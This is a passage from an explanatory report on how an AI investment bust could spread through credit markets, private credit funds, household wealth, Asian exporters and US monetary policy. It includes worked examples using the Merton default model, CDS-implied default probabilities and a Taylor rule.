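| $ million a year | Before | Revenue falls 20% | Revenue falls 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Labour and materials | 800 | 640 | 480 |
| Fixed costs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
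| Interest | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cash left | 60 | 20 | −20 |

After a 40% fall, the contractor cannot pay its interest, and it may fail earlier if part of the loan comes due. Its subcontractors, often ordinary local firms, then go unpaid too.

Some suppliers are better protected. A contractor may collect cancellation fees or find work on power stations and factories, and gas turbine makers have years of orders from other customers. Neoclouds have the least room to adjust, because they have already bought their chips and most of their costs are fixed. The BIS's chart of rising debt groups all these companies as 43 "infrastructure providers" in power, construction, networking, cooling and cloud computing, so it cannot show which would fail first.

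### Why falling share prices raise the risk of default

The BIS economists expected trouble to spread from shares to credit as well as along the supply chain. According to an endnote in the June report, credit would be affected because a fall in a company's value shrinks the margin by which its assets exceed its debts, making default more likely.

The economist Robert Merton turned this idea into a model in 1974. In its simplest form, a company has one debt, D, due in T years, and defaults if its assets are then worth less than D. If the assets are worth V today, have volatility σ and show no upward or downward drift, then:

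Probability of default = N(−[ln(V/D) − σ²T/2] / (σ√T))

N(x) is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For assets of 100, debt of 60 due in one year and volatility of 20%, the formula gives N(−2.45), or about 0.7%. If the assets lose a quarter of their value, it gives N(−1.02), or about 15%.

The shares fall from about 40 to about 16, a much larger percentage drop than in the assets, because shareholders take losses before lenders do. A lender that charged 0.04 percentage points above the safe interest rate to cover expected losses before the fall would have to charge about 1.5 points after it.

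The effect depends heavily on how much the company owed to begin with:

| Debt | Default risk with assets of 100 | Default risk with assets of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 60 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 80 | 15% | 66% |

The same fall in AI valuations could therefore leave Microsoft's bonds safe but ruin a neocloud. Volatility also tends to rise when markets fall. If it rises to 30%, the default risk in the middle row goes to 28%.

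The model leaves out a lot. Real companies have debts due on many dates, and they can run out of cash while their assets are still worth more than they owe. Share prices can also fall because investors no longer hope for spectacular profits, even if ordinary profits would be enough to repay lenders.

### The BIS charts and prices since June

Graph 14.A in the June report compares monthly returns on the S&P 500, the main American share index, with changes in corporate credit spreads from January 1997 to May 2026. Spreads usually widened in months when shares fell. The link was stronger for high-yield or "junk" bonds, issued by weaker companies, than for investment-grade bonds, as Merton's model would predict. The BIS labelled two months on the graph, October 2008 and March 2020.

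Falling shares may not have caused the wider spreads in the chart, because bad news about the economy both lowers share prices and makes defaults more likely. An AI bust might begin with news about AI alone, so the historical pattern is a weaker guide to how it would affect a supermarket's borrowing costs.

Graph 13.B shows the average cost of insuring AI companies' debt with credit default swaps (CDS), which rose by less than 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) between January 2025 and June 2026. This average can change little even when risk rises sharply at individual companies. It weights 14 companies equally, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, so a 140-basis-point rise in Oracle's CDS price alone would raise it by only 10 basis points. It also excludes companies rated below BBB, including CoreWeave.

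The cost of insuring weaker companies' debt has since risen sharply. By mid-October, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 288 basis points, or $2.88 a year per $100 of bonds, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). On 4 December, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue, the cost reached almost 385 basis points. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* adds that Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% that day and that S&P rates its debt BBB−, one notch above junk.

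A CDS price implies a probability of default. If the yearly price is s and bondholders would recover a share R of their money after a default, the probability over five years is roughly 1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R)). With the conventional assumption that R is 40%:

| Company | Five-year CDS price | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (4 December) | 385 basis points | 27% |
| SoftBank, an investor in AI (15 October) | 424 basis points | 30% |
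| CoreWeave (25 November, highest price of the day) | 1,534 basis points | 72% |

These probabilities are too high to use as forecasts, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. *AI债务风险骤升*, from the Chinese investors' news feed CoreWeave Inc-A资讯, made the same point when it reported the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt. Even so, CoreWeave is in serious difficulty with its lenders. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that an S&P analyst told CNBC a spread of 1,000 basis points is generally a sign of distress. In October, CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion and its 2032 bonds traded at 77 cents on the dollar.

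CDS prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records in October, though they were far below Oracle's. A company's shares can rise even as insuring its debt becomes more expensive. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on 23 November, when its board reappointed Jensen Huang as chief executive, but its CDS price set another record that week.

### Borrowers with no connection to AI

An AI bust becomes a credit freeze only if companies outside the industry lose access to loans. Suppose a packaging manufacturer earns $13 million a year before interest and has to replace a $100 million loan. At 8% interest, it pays $8 million a year and has a comfortable $5 million left. At 12%, it has $1 million left and will probably cancel a planned factory. If nobody will lend to it, it defaults even though its sales haven't fallen.

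The longer the freeze lasts, the more companies face that choice. If companies' debts fall due evenly over five years, 5% of the debt would come due during a three-month freeze and 40% during a two-year freeze. The BIS did not specify how long a freeze might last.

Lenders could turn the manufacturer away for several reasons. A fund that has lost money on a data centre may have less to lend, or may need cash to repay investors who want to withdraw. Other lenders may conclude that they have been too relaxed about risk in general. This last reaction is hard to predict because it depends on what lenders believe about their other borrowers as well as on their losses.

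AI can also make credit more expensive while the boom continues, because AI companies want to borrow so much. 杨 reported in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场* that the average spread on investment-grade bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points on 22 October, the widest since May 2025. Meta had just disclosed that it might raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before competitors used up the available funding. The Export-Import Bank of Korea, which has little to do with data centres, postponed a yen bond sale because markets were volatile. Rising oil prices and political turmoil in France also contributed.

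The American spread was 87 basis points, below its ten-year average of about 109. It had passed 600 in late 2008 and reached about 400 in March 2020, so the autumn's trouble came nowhere near freezing credit for strong companies.

Weak companies are having a harder time borrowing. By late November, bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk market, paid more than 12 percentage points above government debt, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The gap for investment-grade bonds had widened by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%. By October, a fund tracking the American junk bond market had lost money for the year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

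### When investors in private credit want their money back

Many small and medium-sized companies cannot sell bonds, so they borrow from private credit funds. These funds now have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology.

Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money, but those sold to ordinary savers usually allow total withdrawals of up to about 5% of the fund each quarter. A $10 billion fund that met the full 5% every quarter would pay out about $1.85 billion in a year and take almost three and a half years to shrink by half, which is far slower than a run on a bank.

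Even withdrawals of 5% a quarter are too fast for a fund whose loans do not trade. Cash and loan repayments usually cannot cover them quarter after quarter, so the fund has to borrow from its bank or sell loans. It will probably sell its best loans, which are easiest to price. The investors who stayed then own a worse portfolio and have more reason to leave.

Funds also don't always enforce their withdrawal limits. In early 2026 a large fund paid out more than its limit allowed, and the BIS economists found that other funds had sold assets to return money they had no contractual duty to return. A manager who refuses withdrawals may find it hard to attract new investors, so paying can seem the better option. If several funds sell assets to pay investors in a bad market, they will all be trying to sell similar loans.

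### The loans to software companies

*AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, BIS Bulletin 128, 2026) examines one part of this market, business development companies (BDCs). These are American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms and must disclose each loan every quarter. The roughly 170 BDCs have $550 billion of assets and make about a fifth of direct loans in the United States.

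BDCs have lent around $115 billion to software companies, a fifth of their lending. Lenders liked software companies because customers paid subscriptions year after year and the companies needed little equipment. AI now threatens those subscriptions, either by doing the software's job more cheaply or by making rival products easier to write. About three quarters of this software lending went to makers of general business tools, such as productivity and automation software, which AI can replace most directly.

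The findings on the loans themselves were reassuring. At the end of 2025, less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than among the BDCs' other loans. Software companies did not have an unusual amount of debt falling due soon. Most of the loans have first claim on the borrower's assets, and the BDCs have borrowed little.

A BDC's shareholders absorb losses before its lenders do. Suppose a BDC has $100 million of loans, including $20 million to software companies, and funded half of the total with shareholders' money. If 30% of the software loans default and the BDC recovers half of what those borrowers owed, it loses $3 million. Its shareholders lose 6% of their investment, and its lenders lose nothing.

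Avalos and colleagues were less comfortable with the pricing of the loans. Business development companies (BDCs) charged software companies no more than other borrowers, and spreads had fallen for all borrowers, which left less interest income to absorb losses. They thought the BDCs might have picked software companies as sound as their other borrowers, or competition might have made the BDCs careless.

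Losses would also hit many lenders at once. About 60% of software lending went to companies that borrow from at least seven business development companies (BDCs), compared with under 10% in 2015. The ten largest BDCs made more than half of the loans.

Missed payments are a late sign of trouble in this market. Some borrowers can pay interest by adding it to their debt, which is called payment in kind. A company that does this for three years on a $100 million loan at 10% never misses a payment, but ends up owing $133 million. Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* cites a broader count, in which about 538 of the 5,000 companies that BDCs had lent to or invested in by the end of the first quarter showed signs of credit stress. Software companies were the largest group. The count includes companies whose loans had merely lost value, so it does not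 contradict the figure of less than 1%.

The evidence conflicts on whether investors have noticed the risk. Avalos and colleagues found that BDCs with many software loans had similar valuations to those with few. But an earlier BIS article, *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), found that shares of the more exposed BDCs had done about 5 percentage points worse than those of the less exposed since October 2025. The earlier article is probably the better guide, because Avalos and colleagues sorted the BDCs by their software lending in 2020, and their data stop at the end of 2025, so they missed part of the slump in software shares that ran until February.

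The same article estimated that private credit funds as a whole had more than $500 billion in loans to companies that sell software by subscription, or 19% of the funds' direct loans. Most of this lending is outside the BDCs, and nobody can check those loans individually.

### When AI succeeds and lenders still lose

The danger to software companies comes from AI working well, while the danger to neoclouds and contractors comes from AI earning too little. A fund that lends to both might seem to have a useful hedge:

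| What happens to AI | Software borrowers | Data-centre borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| It works well and its suppliers earn good profits | Many lose customers | Can repay |
| It disappoints users | Keep their customers | Many cannot repay |
| It works well, but competition drives its price very low | Many lose customers | Many cannot repay |

The hedge fails in the last row, which is close to the outcome in the BIS's model of overbuilding. Customers then get cheap AI that can replace more software, while the data centres earn too little to cover their debts, so both kinds of loan could go bad in the same year.

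### Banks and insurers

Banks lend to private credit funds and give them credit lines, which the funds can draw on when they need cash. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a Financial Stability Board estimate of about $220 billion for these loans and credit lines, and commercial estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion. The Board is an international group of regulators and central banks. JPMorgan Chase alone has more than $220 billion in shareholders' equity, and banks would lose far less than the full amount.

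Banks that lend to funds are usually well protected. If a bank has lent $40 million to a fund with $100 million of loans, the fund's investments would have to lose 60% of their value before the bank lost anything. The larger problem is that in a panic, many funds and companies would draw on their credit lines at once, as companies did in March 2020. Banks would have to supply the money just when they wanted to be careful, and they could respond by lending less to everyone else.

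Banks also provide credit lines to the special purpose vehicles that own data centres. Insurance Journal reported in March that BIS officials thought these vehicles were tying insurers more closely to the hyperscalers.

Insurers are steadier lenders than most because few customers can cash in a life insurance policy or annuity overnight without a penalty. But large losses may force an insurer to buy safer assets, and insurers are among the biggest buyers of corporate bonds. The BIS economists were also concerned about overlapping ties, such as a bank lending to both a fund and an insurer that has invested in that fund. One bad loan could then expose the bank to losses through both.

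### Could this happen faster than a banking crisis?

BIS official Zhang Tao, who said a correction could move much faster than past banking crises, also told Wu that the lighter supervision of non-banks could create blind spots.

Recent history gives some support to his view about speed. Thirteen months passed between the first serious trouble in credit markets in August 2007 and the failure of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank. In March 2020, when hedge funds and other non-banks were selling, markets seized up within about two weeks.

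Banks can fail quickly too. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Private credit, which lends the most to private AI companies, reacts much more slowly. Investors in a closed fund cannot withdraw, its loans have no daily price, and its managers may take a year to acknowledge that a borrower is in trouble. Zhang's view therefore fits bonds, CDS and hedge funds well but fits private credit poorly, because a slow series of write-downs and withdrawals seems more likely there than a crash.

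### How similar is this to 2008?

The June report's comparison with 2008 concerns a freeze in company credit, but what made that crisis so severe was the condition of the lenders. The table compares the two periods on the features that mattered most:

| | Before the 2008 crisis | AI lending in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages, or 9% of American GDP | Very roughly $1.3 trillion of AI-related investment-grade bonds, or 4% of GDP, plus private loans and leases |
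| Borrowers | Households with poor credit, many of whom had put down little or no money | Mostly very profitable companies, but also neoclouds and vehicles with heavy debts |
| Lenders' own debts | Lehman had about $30 of assets for every $1 of equity | The law generally limits BDCs to $2 of debt for every $1 of equity |
| Short-term funding | Investment banks refinanced much of their debt every night | Mostly long-term bonds and committed money, with exceptions |
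| Capital of large American banks | 5.6% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008 | About 13% in 2025 |
| Opacity | Securities built from thousands of mortgages | Private contracts, vehicles and unlisted loans |

Eufinger and Sakasai cite an estimate that AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the American investment-grade market. The AI bond figure applies that share to a market of around $9 trillion. The result is about as large in dollars as subprime lending was, but much of the AI debt is owed by companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, which have far more resources to repay it than subprime borrowers with a house and a modest income had.

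In 2008, losses also spread beyond subprime loans. House prices fell by more than a quarter, which reduced the value of the collateral for about $11 trillion of American home loans, including loans to people with good credit. Data centres and chips secure only a small part of corporate debt. For AI losses to spread as far, lenders would have to lose confidence in companies in general, without a fall in the value of a common asset like housing to cause it.

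The most important difference may be the lenders' own debts. The $3 million loss that cost the BDC's shareholders 6% of their money would have erased about 90% of the equity of a bank with $100 million of assets and Lehman's leverage. Lehman's lenders could also refuse to renew their loans the next morning, so it had to sell assets into a falling market. A fund that can wait a few years can keep a bad loan and recover what it can.

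Losses in the present system could be hard to locate. Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* (2026) reports that business development companies had listed at least 250 software loans, worth more than $9 billion, under other industries, including retail and food production, even though these funds disclose more than other private credit funds. A lender that cannot tell which funds have made bad loans may avoid all of them. In 2007, banks grew reluctant to lend to each other because they did not know who owned the worst mortgages.

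### The case that losses would stay contained

Investors have so far reacted selectively to trouble in AI credit. CoreWeave's bonds collapsed and Oracle's debt became far more expensive to insure, but solid companies could still borrow at spreads below their ten-year average. A general freeze begins when lenders stop distinguishing between weak and strong borrowers.

The industries that AI may disrupt do not look unusually fragile either. Eufinger and Sakasai found that the most exposed industries, such as finance, technology and professional services, had median debt of 2.85 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, compared with about 3.9 times in other industries. But they studied only listed companies, and the software firms that borrow from private credit funds are mostly unlisted and usually carry more debt.

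The telecom bust is an encouraging precedent, since the banking system survived it with less capital than it has today.

### The case that they would not

Calm markets are poor evidence of safety. In mid-2007, American investment-grade spreads were around 100 basis points, and within 18 months they were about six times as wide. Investors who are selective about CoreWeave today may become less selective if a much larger company, such as Oracle, loses its investment-grade rating. Many funds are barred from holding junk debt or can hold only a limited amount, so a downgrade would force some of them to sell, and the junk market would have to absorb tens of billions of dollars of Oracle's bonds.

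The AI industry is also vulnerable because it must keep borrowing to finish projects it has already started, whereas subprime lending did most of its damage through existing loans. John Lloyd, a credit investor at Janus Henderson, expects AI-related debt sales to approach $1 trillion in 2027, according to 杨. Lloyd thinks the market can absorb that amount, but with some turbulence. If it cannot, half-built data centres would stand idle and contractors would lose income, even if no lender had yet suffered a loss.

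A credit freeze could do damage even if no banks failed. Private credit funds could stop making new loans for a year because they needed all their cash to pay departing investors. Avalos and colleagues cite stress tests in which a severe downturn forces these funds into large-scale asset sales. The companies that depend on the funds are too small to sell bonds, and many turned to private credit because banks would not lend to them on the same terms. Some would borrow elsewhere at a higher cost, and others would have to cut investment and jobs to repay loans they had expected to renew.

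## How a fall in AI shares would reach households and other countries

An AI bust could do a lot of damage even if every AI company repaid its debts. American households own roughly $50 trillion of shares and share funds, more than twice their yearly income after tax. AI companies made up 24% of the American stock market's value in 2022 and 40% in 2025. A steep fall in AI shares would make millions of people poorer, and many would spend less.

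### How much less households would spend

Economists call this response the wealth effect. It is much smaller than the loss because people expect to live off their savings for decades, so they spread the loss over many years. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) estimated it in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* by comparing American counties. When share prices rose, counties whose residents owned more shares gained more jobs in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants. Jobs in industries that sell to the whole country showed no such pattern. The economists inferred that each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by about 3.2 cents a year. Most other estimates are between 2 and 5 cents.

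Applied to $50 trillion of shares, these estimates give:

| Fall in share prices | Households' loss | Drop in yearly spending at 2 cents | At 3.2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10tn | $200bn | $320bn | $500bn |
| 50% | $25tn | $500bn | $800bn | $1,250bn |

If AI shares halved and all other shares held steady, the market would fall by 20%. If households spent 3.2 cents less for each dollar of stock wealth they lost, the lost spending would be about 1% of American GDP. The fall in the second row of the table is close to the S&P 500's 49% fall in the dotcom crash.

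Gita Gopinath (2025), formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made a similar calculation in *The crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*. She estimated that a crash on the dotcom scale would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points, which implies that households would spend between 3 and 4 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lost.

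The BIS economists expected a major fall in shares to hurt the economy more than it would have in the past, because households now hold more shares relative to both their income and their total wealth. They were right that these holdings have grown, since share wealth is larger relative to income today than it was even at the peak of the dotcom boom, but their starting dates make the increase look large. They found that share wealth had more than doubled relative to income since 2010, when prices were still recovering from the financial crisis. Their chart of shares as a part of net worth starts at the end of 1998, more than a year before the dotcom peak.

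The richest tenth of Americans own almost nine tenths of the shares, and rich people cut their spending less for each dollar they lose. The estimate of 3.2 cents by Chodorow-Reich and his colleagues already reflects this, because shares were also concentrated among the rich in the years they studied. The estimate would be too high only if ownership has become more concentrated since.

The rich also do a lot of the spending, though economists disagree about how much. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for almost half of consumer spending. In the official household survey, the top fifth accounts for only about 40%. On either measure, businesses that sell holidays, restaurant meals and expensive cars would probably suffer first, and many of their workers own few shares.

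Consumer spending kept growing during the 2001 recession, partly because house prices were rising. Households may not have that support if AI shares fall. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, pointed out in GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* that American house prices were falling and that consumers had been saving very little.

### The profits that share prices assume

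How far AI shares could fall depends partly on how much future profit investors have already paid for. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, with later dividends counting for less:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price, D₁ is next year's dividend and r is the yearly return investors require. Anyone who knows the price and assumes an r can work out how fast dividends must grow to justify that price. The BIS economists used a version by John Campbell and Robert Shiller, which takes logarithms so that growth rates and returns can be added and subtracted. They also assumed that dividends and profits grow at the same rate in the long run.

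Suppose a company pays out half its profit as dividends, and its profit grows quickly until year 10 and by 4% a year after that. The table shows how quickly it has to grow in the first ten years:

| Share price | If investors require 8% a year | If investors require 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times next year's profit | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 40 times next year's profit | 20% | 16% |

The BIS economists calculated the growth implied by the prices of the 30 largest stocks in each of the American, European and Japanese markets, and compared it with each company's typical growth since 2003. For the largest companies, the implied growth was well above what they had recently achieved. American stocks were often much more expensive than their foreign peers. Prices often implied faster growth than even young technology companies had managed, although growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. The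 economists used prices from 26 March 2026, during the sell-off after war broke out in Iran, and shares then recovered strongly.

High prices can also mean that investors are accepting lower returns. In the example, lowering the required return by one point reduces the growth a company needs by four points. The BIS found signs of this too, as the compensation for risk on the largest American stocks has fallen markedly since the pandemic. The decline was broad-based across industries and countries, so enthusiasm for AI cannot explain all of it. If investors became more cautious, shares could fall even if profits grew as expected.

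The OECD (2025), by contrast, argued in its December outlook that technology companies' higher expected earnings supported high share prices. Nvidia and the largest hyperscalers already make large profits, unlike many dotcom companies. The BIS economists acknowledged that earnings were strong but still found shares expensive after allowing for them.

Those earnings partly depend on the boom. If a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $15 billion to supply, Nvidia reports $45 billion of gross profit at once. The hyperscaler deducts the cost from its profit over six years, at $10 billion a year. The two companies' combined profit therefore rises by $35 billion in the first year, before any customer has paid to use the chips. If the orders stop, Nvidia's profit from them disappears while the hyperscaler continues to deduct $10 billion a year.

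Shareholders can also do badly even when a company's profits grow for decades. Cisco, the internet equipment maker, earned nearly four times as much in 2025 as in 2000, but its shares took until December 2025 to regain their dotcom peak. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that intense competition could lower expected profit margins and cause an abrupt market correction even if AI raised productivity.

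### How losses would reach other countries

American companies make up about 64% of the global share index that the BIS used, and many funds worldwide track similar indexes. A European who puts €100,000 into such a fund owns about €64,000 of American shares. If 40% of that is in AI companies and their shares halve, the saver loses €12,800. If the dollar also falls 10% against the euro, the loss rises to about €17,900. Investors tend to buy dollars in a crisis, which often softens such losses, but the dollar weakens in the IMF's AI bust scenario.

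Gopinath estimated that foreign investors could lose more than $15 trillion, about a fifth of the yearly output of all countries outside the United States. Spending per person would probably fall less in other countries than in the United States, because households in most of them keep more of their savings in bank deposits and property.

Asian exporters would suffer more directly. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier and Japan's were about a fifth higher, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Strong exports were hiding weak consumer spending in much of the region. Five companies earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in early 2026.

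The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach 2026, Associated Press). China, South Korea, Taiwan and Southeast Asia supply around 60% of American imports of AI-related products. If a few American companies cut their budgets, they could therefore cause a slump in supplier countries, even where local companies had invested cautiously.

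High prices account for part of the export boom. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026), written for Yicai, reports the OECD's finding that shortages had raised the price of data-centre components and the profits of the few companies that make them. If the price of a memory chip doubles, the exporting country earns twice as much from the same number of chips. When the price drops, profits and tax revenue fall quickly, but factories may keep most of their workers. Korean export revenue would therefore fall by more than Korean production.

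The dotcom crash was harder on some exporters than on the United States. Taiwan's exports fell about 17% in 2001, and the economies of Taiwan and Singapore both shrank that year.

Europe sells less AI equipment, and an AI bust would affect it mainly through its savings and its exports to American customers. GlobalCapital judged the direct risks to be overwhelmingly American but expected a fall in American growth to have severe effects worldwide. Blom thought that uncertainty about the American economy could affect Europe.

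### Lost investment and lost consumption

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. The next table compares the effect of halving that spending with the effect of a 20% fall in share prices, if households spend 3.2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. It assumes 40% of AI investment and 85% of consumer spending pay for American goods and labour. Both percentages are rough guesses, and the table leaves out knock-on effects such as lost jobs.

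| | AI investment halves | Share prices fall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending lost in a year | $365bn | $320bn |
| Part lost by American producers | $146bn | $272bn |
| As a share of American GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Part lost by producers elsewhere | $219bn | $48bn |

On these assumptions, the fall in consumption would harm the United States more than the fall in investment would, but the fall in investment would do far more harm abroad, especially in Asia. A worse crash would widen the gap between the two effects in the United States, because AI investment cannot fall by more than 100% and household share wealth is almost 70 times the four companies' yearly budgets.

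Investment would probably fall before household spending. A company can cancel orders within months, but households take a year or two to adjust fully to a change in their wealth. If share prices have risen quickly, many households will not yet have increased their spending to match, so they will have less to cut.

American growth could also slow without any fall in AI investment. AI spending added roughly a percentage point to growth in 2025 because it was higher than in 2024. If companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, they would keep their suppliers busy but add nothing to growth. Blom estimated that about a third of American growth was related to AI capital spending, so growth would slow noticeably even if that spending only leveled off.

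### Estimates for the world economy

Several institutions have modeled an AI-led fall in markets, using different assumptions:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy prices stay high, share prices fall further and investors demand more compensation for risk | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, credit spreads widen and data-centre investment pauses | GDP 1.3% lower in the first year |
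| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, shares plunge, American investment falls and Asian exports suffer | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| IMF, January 2026 | AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder | Growth 0.4 points lower |

The OECD's scenario is the least useful for judging AI alone, because it includes an energy shock. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) described the other part of the scenario as an "AI-driven stock market crash". According to 冯, the OECD modeled a further correction in global share prices and higher risk premiums, which sounds milder. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, stressed that the scenario was not the organization's forecast.

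Ana Galvao, the Bloomberg analyst who described its scenario to 冯, put the cost at about $1.6 trillion and said that American growth would nearly stop. That is consistent with the rough calculation above, in which lost investment and consumption together cut American GDP by about 1.4%. The IMF expects the economy to grow 2.3% in 2027, and wider credit spreads, greater uncertainty and a complete pause in data-centre building could account for the rest of the slowdown. Galvao added that the losses could be larger if banks ran into trouble.

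The IMF's October scenario begins when AI fails to meet expectations or AI companies earn far less than investors had hoped. It could also begin with a loss of confidence after a destructive cyberattack or an AI system escaping control. The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2028. Measured against that forecast, the worst case would reduce growth to about 2%. That would be slower than in 2001, when growth was roughly 2.5%, but much faster than in 2009, when the world economy did not grow.

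The IMF also modeled two better outcomes. In one, AI raises productivity and the economy grows strongly without much inflation. In the other, AI works but chip makers cannot meet demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. According to 凤凰网, the IMF did not indicate which of the three outcomes was most likely. In its baseline forecast, the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and it still expects the world economy to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026.

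## AI, inflation and interest rates

In early December 2026, the Federal Reserve seemed likely to raise interest rates within days to bring down inflation, just as investors were becoming nervous about AI. Political Wire's *AI Investment Wobbles Inform Monetary Policy Decisions* (2026) quotes an Axios report that called inflation the main problem in the American economy. Axios said the recent trouble in AI shares and corporate debt also mattered for the decision, because AI had done so much to support the economy.

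A central bank raises rates when people and companies try to buy more than the economy can produce, and cuts them when weak spending leaves workers and factories idle. AI affects both spending and production, but at different times. A data centre under construction needs electricians, steel and grid equipment, but it produces nothing until it opens. Its customers may then take years to reorganize their work around AI.

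New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu argued in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity faster than it raises the cost of adopting it. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 employees who handle 1,000 claims a day. It assigns 50 of them to install an AI system, so the other 950 handle 950 claims and each claim costs about 5% more. If the finished system lets all 1,000 employees handle 1,100 claims a day, each claim costs 9% less than at the start. Economists call this initial fall and later rise in productivity the productivity J-curve.

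### Upward pressure on prices

The clearest evidence of rising prices is in hardware. Aldasoro and colleagues found in July that prices of American exports with high AI content had risen markedly over two years, while those of other exports had fallen or barely changed. The BIS said demand for computing power was also pushing up electricity prices, and it expected more pressure on construction and specialized equipment if the boom continued.

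Hardware is a small part of what households buy. If electronics make up 2% of household spending and their prices rise by 10%, consumer inflation goes up by 0.2 percentage points, and only for a year unless prices keep rising. AI also raises spending because shareholders feel richer and because people who expect AI to raise their future income may start spending it early. In standard economic models, this extra spending is enough to make AI inflationary at first. Aldasoro and colleagues nevertheless described the effect on inflation so far as modest.

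Before becoming chair of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could become a powerful force for lower inflation (Schmedders, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*, 2026). By October, Fed officials were increasingly treating the AI boom as a lasting source of inflation (Almazora, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, 2026). In November, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, and that the timing and size of any productivity gains were uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

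The pressure differs between countries. Higher hardware prices give people in exporting countries such as South Korea and Taiwan more to spend, while countries that import the hardware to build data centres pay more for it.

### Downward pressure on prices

AI could restrain inflation by raising productivity, or by making workers harder to employ and more afraid of losing their jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues put a number on the weaker hiring in industries exposed to AI, and found a similar pattern between countries:

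| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| American industries with high and low exposure to AI, third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | Employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the exposed industries |
| Countries more and less prepared for AI, 2023 to 2025 | Unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in the better-prepared countries and was flat in the others |

Neither comparison shows that AI was the cause. The first measures an industry's exposure by the share of data scientists among its employees, which classes technology and finance as highly exposed. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The countries best prepared for AI are mostly rich ones, where hiring was already slowing after the post-pandemic boom.

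Higher unemployment may also do less than usual to hold down wages. Aldasoro and colleagues found signs that countries further ahead in adopting AI have more trouble matching jobless workers to vacancies. If companies want AI engineers but the unemployed are former call-centre staff, companies will keep raising engineers' pay.

AI could lower inflation, but this was not yet evident in August, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). The article also noted that weak housing investment was offsetting the effect of data centres on interest rates. If house building recovers while the AI boom continues, the two industries will compete for electricians and building materials, and inflation could rise further.

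### Two readings of the same boom

When output rises quickly, the economy may be overheating, or AI may have raised the amount the economy can produce. Lenzu warned that the data can look identical in both cases for years.

The right interest rate also depends on the natural rate of interest, or r-star. This is the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep the economy at full capacity with stable inflation once temporary shocks have passed. Nobody can observe it, so economists estimate it from models. If AI raises growth, r-star usually rises, because companies want to borrow more to invest and people who expect to be richer save less.

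A common rule of thumb, based on one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, shows why this matters:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation, 2 is the inflation target, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose inflation is 3% and output is 2% above its old trend:

| | The economy is overheating | Capacity has grown | Capacity has grown and r-star has risen |
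|---|---|---|---|
| r-star | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Output above capacity | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Interest rate from the rule | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

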